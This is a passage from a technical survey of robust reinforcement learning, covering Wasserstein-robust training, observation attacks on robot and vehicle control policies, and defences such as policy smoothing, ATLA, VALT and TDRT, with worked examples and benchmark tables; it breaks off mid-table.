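Yang also gives the number of rounds needed for a chosen accuracy. If costs lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, 175 rounds are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best. The main obstacle is the number of states. CartPole has four coordinates, but a grid with 50 points on each has 6.25 million states. The algorithm in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* reduces the computation, but its bound on computation still grows with the number of states to the power 3.5, so doubling the states multiplies the bound by about 11.

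### Robustness as a penalty

The dual also gives a quick estimate of how much a given radius can lower the expected value. A value function has Lipschitz constant L if V(x) − V(z) is never more than L · d(x,z). Setting λ = L makes the penalty for every move at least as large as the drop in V it produces, so the inner minimum is V(x) and the dual gives E_P₀[V] − Lρ. An adversary limited to a ball of radius ρ in the first-order distance can therefore lower the expected value by at most Lρ per step. In the three-point example L is 6, so the bound is 6.6 at ρ = 0.2, which is exact, and 4.2 at ρ = 0.6, where the true worst case is 5.0. Zhu and colleagues describe a related use, in which the Wasserstein error of a learned model limits the error in the values computed from it.

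Small losses add up because the adversary acts at every step. The discounted return can fall by up to γLρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, L = 6 and ρ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.06 at one step but up to 5.94 in total. A tester can get L from the policy's ordinary value function, without robust training. But if the value drops suddenly, as at the edge of a ledge, no finite L exists and the bound doesn't apply.

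If we replace the minimum with its bound, robust training becomes ordinary training with a penalty on steep value functions. Suppose one policy has an expected value of 10 and L = 20, and another has 9.5 and L = 5. The first is better at ρ = 0.02, where their penalised values are 9.6 and 9.4, but the second is better at ρ = 0.05, where they are 9.0 and 9.25.

Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result of this kind for whole tasks. They estimate one transition model from each recorded episode and draw the ball around the resulting collection of models. The worst-case value is then at least the average value over the models minus κρ, where κ depends on the policy and satisfies

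κ ≤ βγR_max / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward and β is a non-negative constant. Derman and Mannor suggest running ordinary value iteration and subtracting ρ times the right-hand side. This takes little computation and gives a guarantee, but it doesn't make the agent more robust, because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's value and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Only a penalty that varies between policies, as κ does, can change which one is best.

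The guarantee is also weak. With β = 1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 9,900 and the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is negative for any radius above about 0.01.

### Learning the worst case from samples

Q-learning can include the adversary without a separate programme at each state. According to Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, the robust Q-learning of Neufeld and Sester (2024) handles discounted tasks with deterministic policies and stores its values in a table. Duality suggests the following target after a step to s′:

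r + γ { min over z of [ max over a′ of Q(z,a′) + λ d(s′,z) ] − λρ }

All next states that can follow the same state and action must share one λ. If an implementation optimises λ separately for each sample, the adversary can no longer concentrate its budget on the most vulnerable outcomes. In the three-point example with ρ = 0.2, this mistake gives a worst case of 7.04 instead of 6.6.

Hou and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, use neural networks. Their algorithm, WRAAC, runs the ordinary simulator but shifts each recorded next state before using it to train the value network. For the second-order distance, the shifted state is approximately

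z = s′ − ∇V(s′)/λ

which is a step towards lower value. The agent itself continues from the true next state. If the shifts are smaller than the radius allows, λ should fall so that they grow.

The printed algorithm seems to have two signs reversed. Its formula moves z towards lower cost, which helps the agent, and its update raises λ when the shifts are already too small. Implementations should correct both.

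WRAAC can also evaluate the value network at states the agent has never visited, where the network's estimates may be poor. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using divergences such as KL and assuming that the worst case contains only next states that can occur in training. Without this assumption, learning purely by interaction can require exponentially many samples.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the longest move instead of the average one. Every outcome can move by up to ρ, but no further, so there is no shared budget and no λ. Finding the worst point within ρ is still NP-hard for neural networks. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the minimum with a smooth version. Written for values, it is

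−η log E[ exp(−V(z)/η) ]

where z is drawn uniformly from all points within ρ. Suppose half of these points have value 10 and half have value 6. The formula gives 6.07 at η = 0.1, 6.7 at η = 1 and 7.8 at η = 10. A small η approaches the true minimum of 6, while a large one approaches the average of 8, which is no better than training with random noise. When ρ and η are both small and η is much smaller than ρ, the method amounts to penalising the average slope, as in the Lipschitz argument.

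Hafsi and colleagues adjust the policy directly, but changing the policy can change which environment is worst. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, and its worst-case return is the smaller of 4 + θ and 6 − θ. The best choice is θ = 1, but the two slopes there are +1 and −1, so an algorithm that follows either one overshoots. Hafsi and colleagues find all the environments that tie for worst and, for each direction of change in the policy, use the least favourable of their slopes. If only one environment is worst and certain stability conditions hold, the method reduces to an ordinary policy gradient in that environment. In their small test problems, the learned policies closely matched the exact solutions.

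| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's programme | Separate choice at each step; a known model or recorded disturbances | Policy within a chosen error of the best | Small grids of states |
| Derman and Mannor's penalty | Finite states and actions; a model from each episode | Lower bound on worst-case value | As large as ordinary value iteration allows |
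| Neufeld and Sester's Q-learning | Discounted task; a reference model | Convergence to the robust values | A table of states and actions |
| WRAAC | Bounded states; continuous, bounded costs | Local minimum, if learning rates shrink suitably | Neural networks; tested on four-number states |
| Entropic ∞-Wasserstein | A smoothing level η | Near-stationary point; samples grow as 1/error⁴ for non-convex problems | Neural networks |
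| Hafsi and colleagues' policy gradient | Fixed task length; bounded states and actions | In finite problems, steady improvement towards a stationary policy | Exact for small problems; approximate with neural networks |

Yang's programme is the safest choice for a small problem with a known model because its result can be checked. The realistic options for a robot with continuous states are methods that use neural networks, but their guarantees do not cover errors in the value network.

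### Choosing the radius from data

If the ambiguity set contains the true dynamics, the policy's true return is at least its worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément uses this to show that a set with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true dynamics gives a return guarantee with at least 95 per cent confidence. With a separate ball for each of 1,000 state-action pairs, the simplest way to reach 95 per cent overall is to divide the remaining 5 per cent equally, which allows each ball only a 0.005 per cent chance of missing the true dynamics. A single disturbance distribution that applies everywhere doesn't require dividing the 5 per cent this way, and Yang shows that the confidence then doesn't fall with the number of steps.

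Concentration bounds give the radius needed for a chosen confidence, but they scale badly with dimension. In Derman and Mannor's bound, the radius shrinks with the number of observations n as

ρ ∝ n^(−1/max(m,2))

where m is the number of states times the number of actions. With 10 states and two actions, halving the radius takes 2²⁰ times as much data, or about a million times. A bound of the same form for a disturbance with three coordinates requires only eight times as much. The bound also contains constants that the theorem does not specify, so it shows how fast the radius can shrink but not what it should be. *Robust Markov Decision Processes with Data-Driven, Distance-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2022) reports that several distances can balance caution against such guarantees in numerical experiments.

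The data used to set the radius must come from the environment where the agent will work, because more simulator runs shrink the radius around the simulator even if it is very inaccurate.

### Choosing the radius from known tolerances

Engineers often know how far a mass or motor force can differ from its nominal value. A tester can convert this range into a radius by comparing next states in the nominal and altered simulators, as WR2L does, and taking the largest distance between them over the states the trained policy visits.

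In CartPole, with the pole upright and at rest, raising the force from 10 to 11 newtons changes the cart's next speed by 0.020 and the pole's angular speed by 0.029. The two next states are 0.035 apart, so that is the radius for a 10 per cent tolerance in the force in that state. Hou and colleagues used a radius of about 2.45, which is 70 times as large.

By the same calculation, the tenfold force, under which the robust policy still outlasted the ordinary one, is at a distance of 3.2, outside the ball used in training. The pole mass of 1.25, beyond which both policies failed, is at a distance of only about 0.08. Robust training maximises worst-case performance within the ball, but when the radius is large, that performance may still be poor. The radius therefore doesn't show which changes a policy will survive.

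A Wasserstein ball also allows changes that no tolerance produces. With a radius of 0.035, the adversary can tilt the pole by 0.035 radians (2 degrees) at every step, and an episode ends at 12 degrees. A change in force, by contrast, affects only the speeds at first. Giving the angle more weight in the distance limits such tilts and leaves more of the radius for realistic changes.

### Choosing the radius from a validation curve

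If neither data nor tolerances determine the radius, the tester can train policies at several radii and compare them. The robot in the earlier example earns 10 for a path 0.2 metres from a ledge, 8 for a path 1.0 metre from it, and nothing if it falls. In this version, it can also wait safely for a reward of 5, and the real disturbance can be as large as 0.1 metres in the first-order Wasserstein distance.

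| Training radius | What the robot does | Clean return | Worst return at 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.048 | Takes the short path | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.048 to 0.375 | Takes the long path | 8 | 7.2 |
| Above 0.375 | Waits | 5 | 5.0 |

If the radius is too small, the clean return is as high as after ordinary training, but the return drops sharply under disturbance. If it is too large, both returns are low and close together, because the agent avoids anything risky. At a very large radius, every policy may do equally badly against the training adversary, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

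The last column uses the same disturbance for every policy. Comparing each policy at its own training radius would be misleading, because a larger ball can only lower the worst-case return. A sensible radius is the smallest one that gives close to the best return under the expected disturbance. The tester should repeat training with several random seeds and then measure the chosen policy on dynamics not used to choose the radius.

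## Which attacks Wasserstein training can stop

Abdullah and colleagues designed WR2L for agents whose simulator is inaccurate, and in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* they tested it by changing the physics. An attacker may instead alter what the agent observes or learns from, without changing the physics. Searches found no published test of WR2L under an observation attack. The arguments below about each attack are therefore inferences from WR2L's objective, not results from the paper.

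### Treating a false observation as a change in dynamics

A false observation does harm only through the action it leads to. To someone who sees only the true states, the agent would look as if it were taking its usual action in an environment whose responses had been altered. We can then ask how far this altered environment is from the real one.

Take a deterministic policy, which always chooses the action π(s) in state s, and define two constants:

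- L_π is the most the action changes per unit of change in the observation.
- L_a is the most the next-state distribution moves, in first-order Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the action.

If the attacker replaces s with a false observation ŝ at most ε away, the action changes by at most L_π·ε. The next-state distribution therefore moves by at most L_a times that amount:

W₁( P(·|s,π(ŝ)), P(·|s,π(s)) ) ≤ L_a · L_π · ε

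The attack has the same effect as replacing the real environment with one that responds to π(s) exactly as the real one responds to π(ŝ). This replacement lies within L_a·L_π·ε of the real environment in every state. If the agent trained against a full first-order ball of at least that radius, the ball contains the replacement, so the attack cannot push the return below the worst-case return over the ball. The ball's adversary can choose a different change in each state, so the argument also covers attackers that act only in some states or at random.

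For example, suppose a robot's next position moves by 0.1 metres per unit of force (L_a = 0.1), and its policy changes the force by 5 units per metre of observed position (L_π = 5). An observation error of ε = 0.3 metres changes the force by up to 1.5 units and the next position by up to 0.15 metres, so the radius must be at least 0.15. A radius of 0.05 covers errors only up to ε = 0.1.

Rewards that depend on the action need an extra term, because the ball contains only changes to the transitions. When a robot is penalised for the energy it uses, for instance, the penalty under attack depends on π(ŝ) instead of π(s). If the reward changes by at most 0.01 per unit of force, the attack can reduce the reward by a further 0.01 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.015 per step, and the discounted return by up to a further 1.5 with γ = 0.99.

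L_π also has to use the same distance measure as the attack budget, which usually applies to each coordinate separately. In the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, changing all 39 numbers in the observation by 0.3 moves it by 1.87 in Euclidean distance. A tester who measured L_π in Euclidean distance but put ε = 0.3 into the formula would get a radius about six times too small.

A valid guarantee can still be useless. A policy that chooses between separate actions, such as left and right, has no finite L_π because it jumps from one action to another. The radius can still be set to the largest difference that changing the action can make to the next state. In CartPole, with the pole upright and at rest, switching from a push to the left to a push to the right moves the next state by 0.70. A ball of that radius covers every observation attack in that state, but it also lets the adversary tilt the pole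 by 0.70 radians (40 degrees) in one step, and the episode ends at 12 degrees. Every policy fails immediately in such an environment, so the guaranteed return is close to zero.

### Moving the agent and misleading it

A policy can be the best possible under changed dynamics and still fail completely under a tiny observation attack. Suppose a thin wall stands at position 0, and a robot starts at −0.01 or +0.01 metres with equal probability. If the robot steps away from the wall, it reaches a mark 1 metre from the wall. If it steps towards the wall, it falls where it is. It earns 10 if it ends at least 0.5 metres from the wall, and nothing otherwise. The best policy steps left at −0.01 and right at +0.01.

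With a radius of 0.05, the worst dynamics move a tenth of the probability from the mark to just under 0.5 metres from the wall, lowering the return to 9. No other policy does better. But an attacker who shifts the observation by 0.02 can make a robot at −0.01 observe +0.01, or a robot at +0.01 observe −0.01, so that it steps into the wall.

| Policy | Clean return | Worst dynamics, radius 0.05 | Observation shifted by 0.02 |
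|---|---|---|---|
| Step away from the wall | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Always step left | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Training against the worst dynamics selects the first policy, while training against the worst observations selects the second. The Wasserstein radius would have to be about 1 metre to cover the attack, and at that radius the adversary can remove all the reward from either policy.

The two kinds of training differ in how they value a perturbation. In robust training, the adversary moves the agent to another state z, which the agent observes correctly and acts on, so the resulting value is V(z). *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) describes a dynamics attack of this kind on a simulated four-legged robot, in which the attacker searches for the nearby state with the lowest value. An observation attack leaves the agent in s but makes it act as though it were in z, so the resulting value is Q(s,π(z)).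 In the wall example, V is 10 on both sides, so moving the robot by 0.02 doesn't reduce its value, but shifting its observed position by the same amount can remove all of it. Robust training therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid a policy that changes abruptly.

The methods of *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* and Wang and colleagues both replace a changed distribution with shifted inputs, which makes it easy to miss a difference in what the shift represents. Shifting an image classifier's input amounts to giving it a false observation, whereas shifting a value function's input means that the agent is actually in a different state.

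Dynamics training can still help indirectly. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) separates weaknesses caused by a policy whose actions change abruptly from those caused by the environment, and illustrates the second kind with two bridges over a deep valley. A traveller who can see clearly may prefer the shorter, narrow bridge, but the wide one is safer in fog. The Wasserstein-trained robot in the earlier example made the same kind of choice when it took the longer path away from the ledge. It is just as easy to mislead on that path, but a wrong step is less likely to end in a fall.

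Smoothness does not protect against changed dynamics. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the agent has already chosen its action when the change takes effect. In the extreme case, a policy that always outputs the same action is immune to observation attacks but cannot react when a robot it controls starts to slip.

### What WR2L's adversary leaves out

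The derivation assumes that the agent trained against every environment in the ball, but WR2L's adversary chooses only a few physical constants, which stay fixed while the agent acts. Suppose a cart's next speed is v + 0.1ku, where v is its current speed, u is the force the policy chooses and k is the motor's strength, which the adversary can set between 0.8 and 1.2. When u = 0, changing k has no effect on the cart's speed. But with L_π = 5 and ε = 0.3, a false observation can change u from 0 to 1.5, which changes the next speed by 0.15 when k = 1. Another false observation can push the cart the other way at the next step.

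RARL's adversary comes closer because it can apply a different force at every step. An adversary that changes the agent's action by up to L_π·ε would come closer still, since it could reproduce the effect of any false observation within the budget without an estimate of L_a.

WR2L does not limit L_π either, and the tester can measure it only after training. With L_a = 0.1, a radius of 0.05 covers observation errors of up to 0.1 if L_π is 5, but only up to 0.01 if L_π is 50. Policy smoothing limits L_π, as do specially built networks such as those in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023).

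Contact with the ground or with objects can make L_a very large. If a robot lifts its foot 5.1 centimetres to clear a 5-centimetre step, lifting it 2 millimetres less would make it trip. A radius large enough to cover that moment would make the agent far too cautious everywhere else.

To avoid estimating either constant, a tester can start the simulator twice from the same state, once with the action π(s) and once with π(ŝ), and compare the distance between the two next states with the training radius. If the distance often exceeds the radius, the training did not cover the attack. If it never does, that result holds only for the attacks tried.

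### Attacks outside the promise

At best, Wasserstein training guarantees a minimum return. It does not rule out attacks that impose a behaviour without lowering the return below that minimum. For example, an attacker could lure a delivery car past a particular shop, or raise the return by making the policy break safety limits, as in the attacks of Liu and colleagues.

A policy can earn a high return and still behave unsafely, even without an attacker. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and tested it with friction, masses, delays and other conditions outside the training range. PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes, both had a success rate of 99.6 per cent. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the set limit in 84 per cent of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation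 never did. Owners who want a safety guarantee have to include the safety cost in the robust objective.

An adversarial opponent changes the true state, so in principle a Wasserstein ball of dynamics could include its behaviour. The ball's radius would have to be at least as large as the greatest difference a legal move can make in one step. In Go, the policy would then have to prepare for every legal reply, which amounts to solving the game. WR2L varies physical constants, which cannot represent an opponent's strategy.

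Robust training does not stop an attacker from copying a WR2L policy, because the attacker can still observe the policy's actions and imitate them. Perturbations computed on the copy are observation attacks, so the limits above apply to them.

Poisoned training data can move the centre of the ball. If a tampered simulator produces next states 0.03 from the true ones, a ball of radius 0.05 around the simulator still contains every environment within 0.02 of the real one, by the triangle inequality. If the shift is 0.08, the real environment lies outside the ball, and the guarantee no longer applies to it.

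WR2L measures distance as an average, so a simulator that is badly wrong only after a rare backdoor trigger can still be close to the real environment. WR2L's robustness does not extend to poisoned rewards, because the agent would train for the wrong objective in every environment in the Wasserstein ball.

### Dynamics-trained policies under observation attack

*RobustRLlib* has the broadest cross-test. Chen and colleagues altered the observations of Hopper policies with three kinds of random noise and with a gradient attack at ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05. They also altered the actions, the dynamics and the timing of signals.

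Domain randomisation with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, came first under changed dynamics and delays. ATLA-SA, which trains a PPO policy against a learned observation attacker and penalises abrupt changes in the policy, came first under altered observations and altered actions. The derivation would suggest the result for altered actions, because a false observation causes harm by changing the action.

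The observation result is weaker evidence about attackers than it looks, because the score averages the gradient attack with random noise, which is a much easier test. The gradient attack also needs a network without memory. The winner, ATLA-SA, uses a network with memory, so it is unclear how well the attack worked on it.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) reports a test of stronger attackers against two walking policies for a four-legged robot, one trained with domain randomisation and one without. The researchers trained adversaries that could alter the robot's commands and observations and push its body, then reduced the allowed perturbations until each policy withstood its adversary. The randomised policy withstood larger perturbations. Fine-tuning it against the adversaries improved it further, even against new adversaries trained for the final test. Because the adversaries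 could also alter commands and push the robot, the comparison does not show how much randomisation helped against false observations alone.

### Observation-trained policies under changed dynamics

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports the reverse test, in which agents trained under gradient attacks with default physics and then faced changed physics. They earned more reward than ordinary agents trained for the same number of steps, across a wide range of cart masses and pole lengths, with similar gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the attack-trained agents also did well at the default settings, so part of the gain may come from better training in general.

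Chen and colleagues' main comparison, which covers 220 disturbances, supports the same conclusion. Nearly all the disturbances are physical changes, such as altered gravity or weaker motors. Methods that train in altered environments scored 6.6 points higher than the algorithms they build on, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. A group of three methods that don't change the physics, two of which train against observation attacks, gained 5.5 points. The uncertainty intervals, 3.8 to 9.6 and 2.8 to 8.3, overlap heavily.

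That does not show that observation training protects against changed physics. The two observation-trained methods trained for about 5 million steps, while the ordinary PPO policy they were compared with trained for 2 million. ATLA-SA's memory may also let it infer the physics from recent observations. Either difference could account for much of the gain.

In one of the two robot-arm tasks in *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an object's position and colour changed together. ATLA, which trains against a learned observation attacker, was less robust on this task than RSC, which rewrites past experience to break misleading links of this kind. The test suited RSC, but it shows that resistance to false observations does not carry over to every change in the environment.

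### Training against several kinds of disturbance

An agent can also train against attacks on more than one channel at once. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024, later revised) describes one such method, ASA-PPO (Erdem and Üre, 2025), in which the adversary divides a single budget between the agent's observations and its actions. Agents trained against only one kind of attack remained vulnerable to mixtures of the two, while ASA-PPO agents withstood both kinds, separately and together.

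*RobustVLA* (2025) applies a related idea to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. It penalises the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that measures how strongly the output responds to the input. This penalty acts directly on L_π. The method improved robustness to five image changes, including rotation and partial blocking, and to three action changes. These were ordinary disturbances, which are easier to withstand than an attack that searches for the worst input.

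Combined disturbances remain difficult to defend against. When Chen and colleagues changed Hopper's physics, disturbed its motors and delayed its actions at once, ATLA-SA's score fell to less than half its undisturbed level.

### Reward-preserving attacks

No single adversary strength suits every situation, whichever channel the adversary uses during training. Even a small disturbance may be fatal when the agent is on a narrow bridge, but in an open field it can recover from a large one.

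Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength to the situation. Despite the name, these are not attacks that leave the return intact. They are a training tool that limits the damage so that a share α of the gap between the worst-case and the clean return stays within reach:

Q under attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

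If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to earn 68. A neural network estimates the return at each attack strength, and the method finds the strongest of 40 candidate strengths that meets this condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually at or below that level but occasionally above it, so that the network learns to estimate returns across the whole range.

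Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a HalfCheetah agent for 30 million steps with observation attacks of this kind. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The resulting agent outperformed agents trained with randomly chosen strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength but much worse at others. A tester should therefore attack a hardened agent at several strengths, including some weaker than those it trained on. The results come from three training runs per setting on a single robot.

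The same idea could make Wasserstein training less cautious. In a small grid world, Schott and colleagues used an approximate second-order Wasserstein distance to limit how far the adversary could change the dynamics. The agent trained with ordinary robust training avoided the path to the goal, while the agent trained with the α = 0.3 version reached the goal.

The earlier choice between two paths shows how α works, if we assume that the adversary uses its full allowance. The short path is worth 10 without a disturbance and 5 at a radius of 0.1 metres, while the long path is worth 8 and 7.2 under the same conditions. With α = 0.6, the short path is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.0 and the long path 7.68, so the robot takes the short path. With α = 0.3, the short path is worth 6.5 and the long path 7.44, so it takes the long path. Schott and colleagues have not yet tested the dynamics version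 with neural networks.

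## Training a policy to withstand altered observations

Wasserstein training does not stop a policy from changing its action abruptly when its observation changes slightly. The simplest defence against observation attacks is to penalise this sensitivity during training. Other methods train the policy against an attacker or estimate the worst an attacker could do, and a few come with a proof of robustness.

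### Policy smoothing

Zhang and colleagues proposed the standard form of policy smoothing in 2020, in the paper that introduced the SA-MDP. Their PPO version, SA-PPO, minimises

L(π) = L_PPO(π) + κ · E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) ]

L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss. The added term, weighted by κ, penalises the largest change in the policy's action distribution that any allowed observation ŝ can cause.

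Suppose a vehicle brakes with probability 0.9 at the true observation and 0.2 at the worst allowed one. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If training raises the probability of braking at the worst observation to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

The exact maximum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so implementations approximate it. A gradient search such as PGD can miss the worst observation and make the penalty too small. Convex relaxation computes bounds that contain every output the network could produce, so the penalty is at least as large as the true one. Yamabe and colleagues use convex relaxation in their experiments.

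Smoothing doesn't require guessing what the attacker wants, but it can stop the policy from reacting to real differences. For example, a gripper 2 centimetres from a handle should move forward, while one touching the handle should pull. If the difference between these positions is within the attack budget, a policy can't be smooth and also act correctly in both.

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, combined smoothing with other techniques to train one policy to steer four agents across an 8 × 8 grid. An ordinary PPO policy brought 95.8 per cent of agents to their goals without an attack, but only 2.5 per cent under the most damaging of 21 disturbances. Ahmed added the SA-PPO penalty and a penalty for sensitivity to random noise, perturbed about 30 per cent of the training observations, and chose the checkpoint that did best under attack rather than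 the one with the best clean score. This raised worst-case success to 59.2 per cent without reducing clean success. Further training to keep the policy's preferred action stable under noise raised worst-case success to 77.5 per cent.

Ahmed computed the training perturbations on a frozen copy of the original policy. When the attacker's network changed along with the defender's, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

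The 77.5 per cent figure may be too high. With a budget of 0.20, a single FGSM step reduced the ordinary policy's success to 2.5 per cent, while PGD with five random starts left it at 72.5 per cent. PGD should normally be the stronger attack, so a better search might lower the hardened policies' scores too.

### Training against a learned attacker

SA-PPO considers one observation at a time, but an attacker can plan over a whole episode. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which repeats two steps:

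1. Freeze the agent and train an attacker, by reinforcement learning, to minimise the agent's return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the false observations it produces.

Such an attacker is hard to train when observations are large. PA-ATLA, from 2022, makes this easier by having the attacker choose only the direction in which to push the agent's action. A gradient search then finds a false observation that pushes the action that way. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the attacker chooses 8 numbers instead of 111.

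Both methods take many training steps because the attacker needs its own experience. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) used 10 million steps for ATLA on three robot tasks and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as for SA-PPO.

### Estimating the worst case without a separate attacker

WocaR, also from 2022, trains a second value network to estimate the return under the worst attack. It uses convex relaxation to work out which actions an attacker could induce, so it needs no extra steps in the environment. The agent learns from a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values. WocaR also smooths the policy, mainly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

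Regret-based training, such as RAD (2024), minimises the difference between a policy's value without an attack and its value under attack. Suppose one policy earns 10 normally and 6 under attack, and another earns 7 and 5.5. Worst-case training selects the first because it earns more under attack, while minimising regret selects the second because it loses only 1.5 rather than 4. A policy that always earns 2 has no regret, so regret is useful only alongside the return.

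The 2025 method of Nakanishi and colleagues, virtual alternative training (VALT), keeps ATLA's attacker but does not train it by reinforcement learning. The attacker's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so the agent's own value network can show how harmful each false observation would be. One version, VALT-SOFT, chooses false observations with probability

ν(ŝ|s) ∝ exp( −V(s,ŝ)/α )

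where V(s,ŝ) is the value of being in state s but acting on ŝ. If two false observations lead to values of 10 and 6, the attacker picks the worse one 88 per cent of the time at α = 2, but only 55 per cent of the time at α = 20. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes random observations with the worst one that a gradient search can find.

VALT builds on SAC. The table shows each policy's lowest average return across the attacks that Nakanishi and colleagues tried. ATLA, PA-ATLA and VALT also used smoothing on most of the tasks.

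| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| PPO with smoothing | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| WocaR | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothing | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
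| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

VALT did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but smoothing alone was best on the other two tasks. On Ant, the smoothed PPO policy beat every other defence in the table, though it is the oldest. The base algorithm also matters a lot. On Hopper, SAC without any defence withstood the attacks better than every defended PPO policy, so VALT's lead over ATLA there doesn't come from the defence alone. VALT's clearest advantage is that it needs only 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the task.

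### Why resisting one attacker does not mean resisting another

Most of these methods assume that the attacker wants to lower the return. Suppose a delivery vehicle at a junction gets a return of 10 for turning left, 9.5 for turning right and 0 for hitting a barrier. It normally turns left. One false observation makes it hit the barrier, and another makes it turn right.

An attacker trained to minimise the return sends the vehicle into the barrier, and ATLA teaches the vehicle to resist this. The attacker can then only make it turn right, which lowers the return by 0.5, so the vehicle gains little by learning to resist that as well. Regret-based training has the same weakness, because the regret is also 0.5. An attacker who owns a shop on the right can therefore still steer the vehicle towards it.

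Smoothing penalises any change in the action, whether or not it costs reward. It therefore discourages the wrong turn as much as the crash.

### Time-discounted robust training

Yamabe and colleagues developed time-discounted robust training (TDRT), which they describe as the first defence designed for behaviour-targeted attacks. Ideally, the defender would limit the attacker's gain, meaning the extra reward the attack earns on the attacker's own task. The defender doesn't know that task, so the researchers looked for a limit that holds for any task.

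Let KLₜ be the average divergence, at step t, between the policy's normal action distribution and its distribution under attack. Let R̄ be the largest reward the attacker can earn in one step. The printed theorem states that

( gain / (√2 · R̄) )² ≤ Σ γᵗ KLₜ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.0001 at every step, the right-hand side is 1, so the gain is at most 1.4 R̄. The attacker's return could be as high as 100 R̄, so this looks like a strong guarantee.

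However, the theorem is wrong for the ordinary discounted return. The proof uses a return multiplied by 1 − γ and never converts it back. Suppose a policy presses a switch with probability 0.01 at each step, and the attacker earns 1 on every step after the switch is first pressed. An attack that raises the probability to 0.01147 keeps the divergence just below 0.0001 but increases the attacker's expected return by 3.4, from 49.8 to 53.2.

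With the scaling corrected, the same argument gives a weaker limit for rewards between 0 and R̄:

gain ≤ R̄/(1 − γ) · √( ½ Σ γᵗ KLₜ )

With a divergence of 0.0001 per step, the gain is now at most 7.1 R̄. At 0.02 per step, the limit reaches 100 R̄, which gives the defender no information. The braking policy had a divergence of 0.04 even after smoothing, so a policy can be fairly smooth and still have no useful guarantee.

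The corrected limit still supports the idea behind TDRT, because early divergences count for more than late ones. An attacker who changes the agent's course early has more time to profit from it. TDRT therefore minimises

L(π) = −J(π) + λ · max over ν of Σ γᵗ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π∘ν(·|sₜ) )

where J is the return on the agent's own task. The only important difference from SA-PPO is the factor γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty has only 5 per cent of its initial weight after 300 steps, which leaves the policy freer to react to what it sees later in the episode.

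The policy doesn't receive the step number, so early visits to a state also provide some protection when that state occurs later. States that occur only late in an episode get very little protection. An attacker could exploit this by waiting, but the published tests perturb the observations from the start.

The printed algorithm also gives the penalty the wrong sign, adding it to an objective that training maximises. This would make the policy more sensitive to altered observations, so implementations should subtract the penalty. They should also hold the clean action distribution fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so that training moves the policy's response to altered observations towards its normal behaviour.

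### Results on hardened robot arms

Yamabe and colleagues tested these defences on the ten robot-arm tasks they had used for the Behaviour Imitation Attack, with the same budget of 0.3. They attacked each victim in six ways, including random noise. The table shows the highest average reward that any attack earned on the attacker's task, so lower is better. The last two columns show the victim's return on its own task, the opposite of the attacker's, when there is no attack.

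| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT | Clean, SA-PPO | Clean, TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
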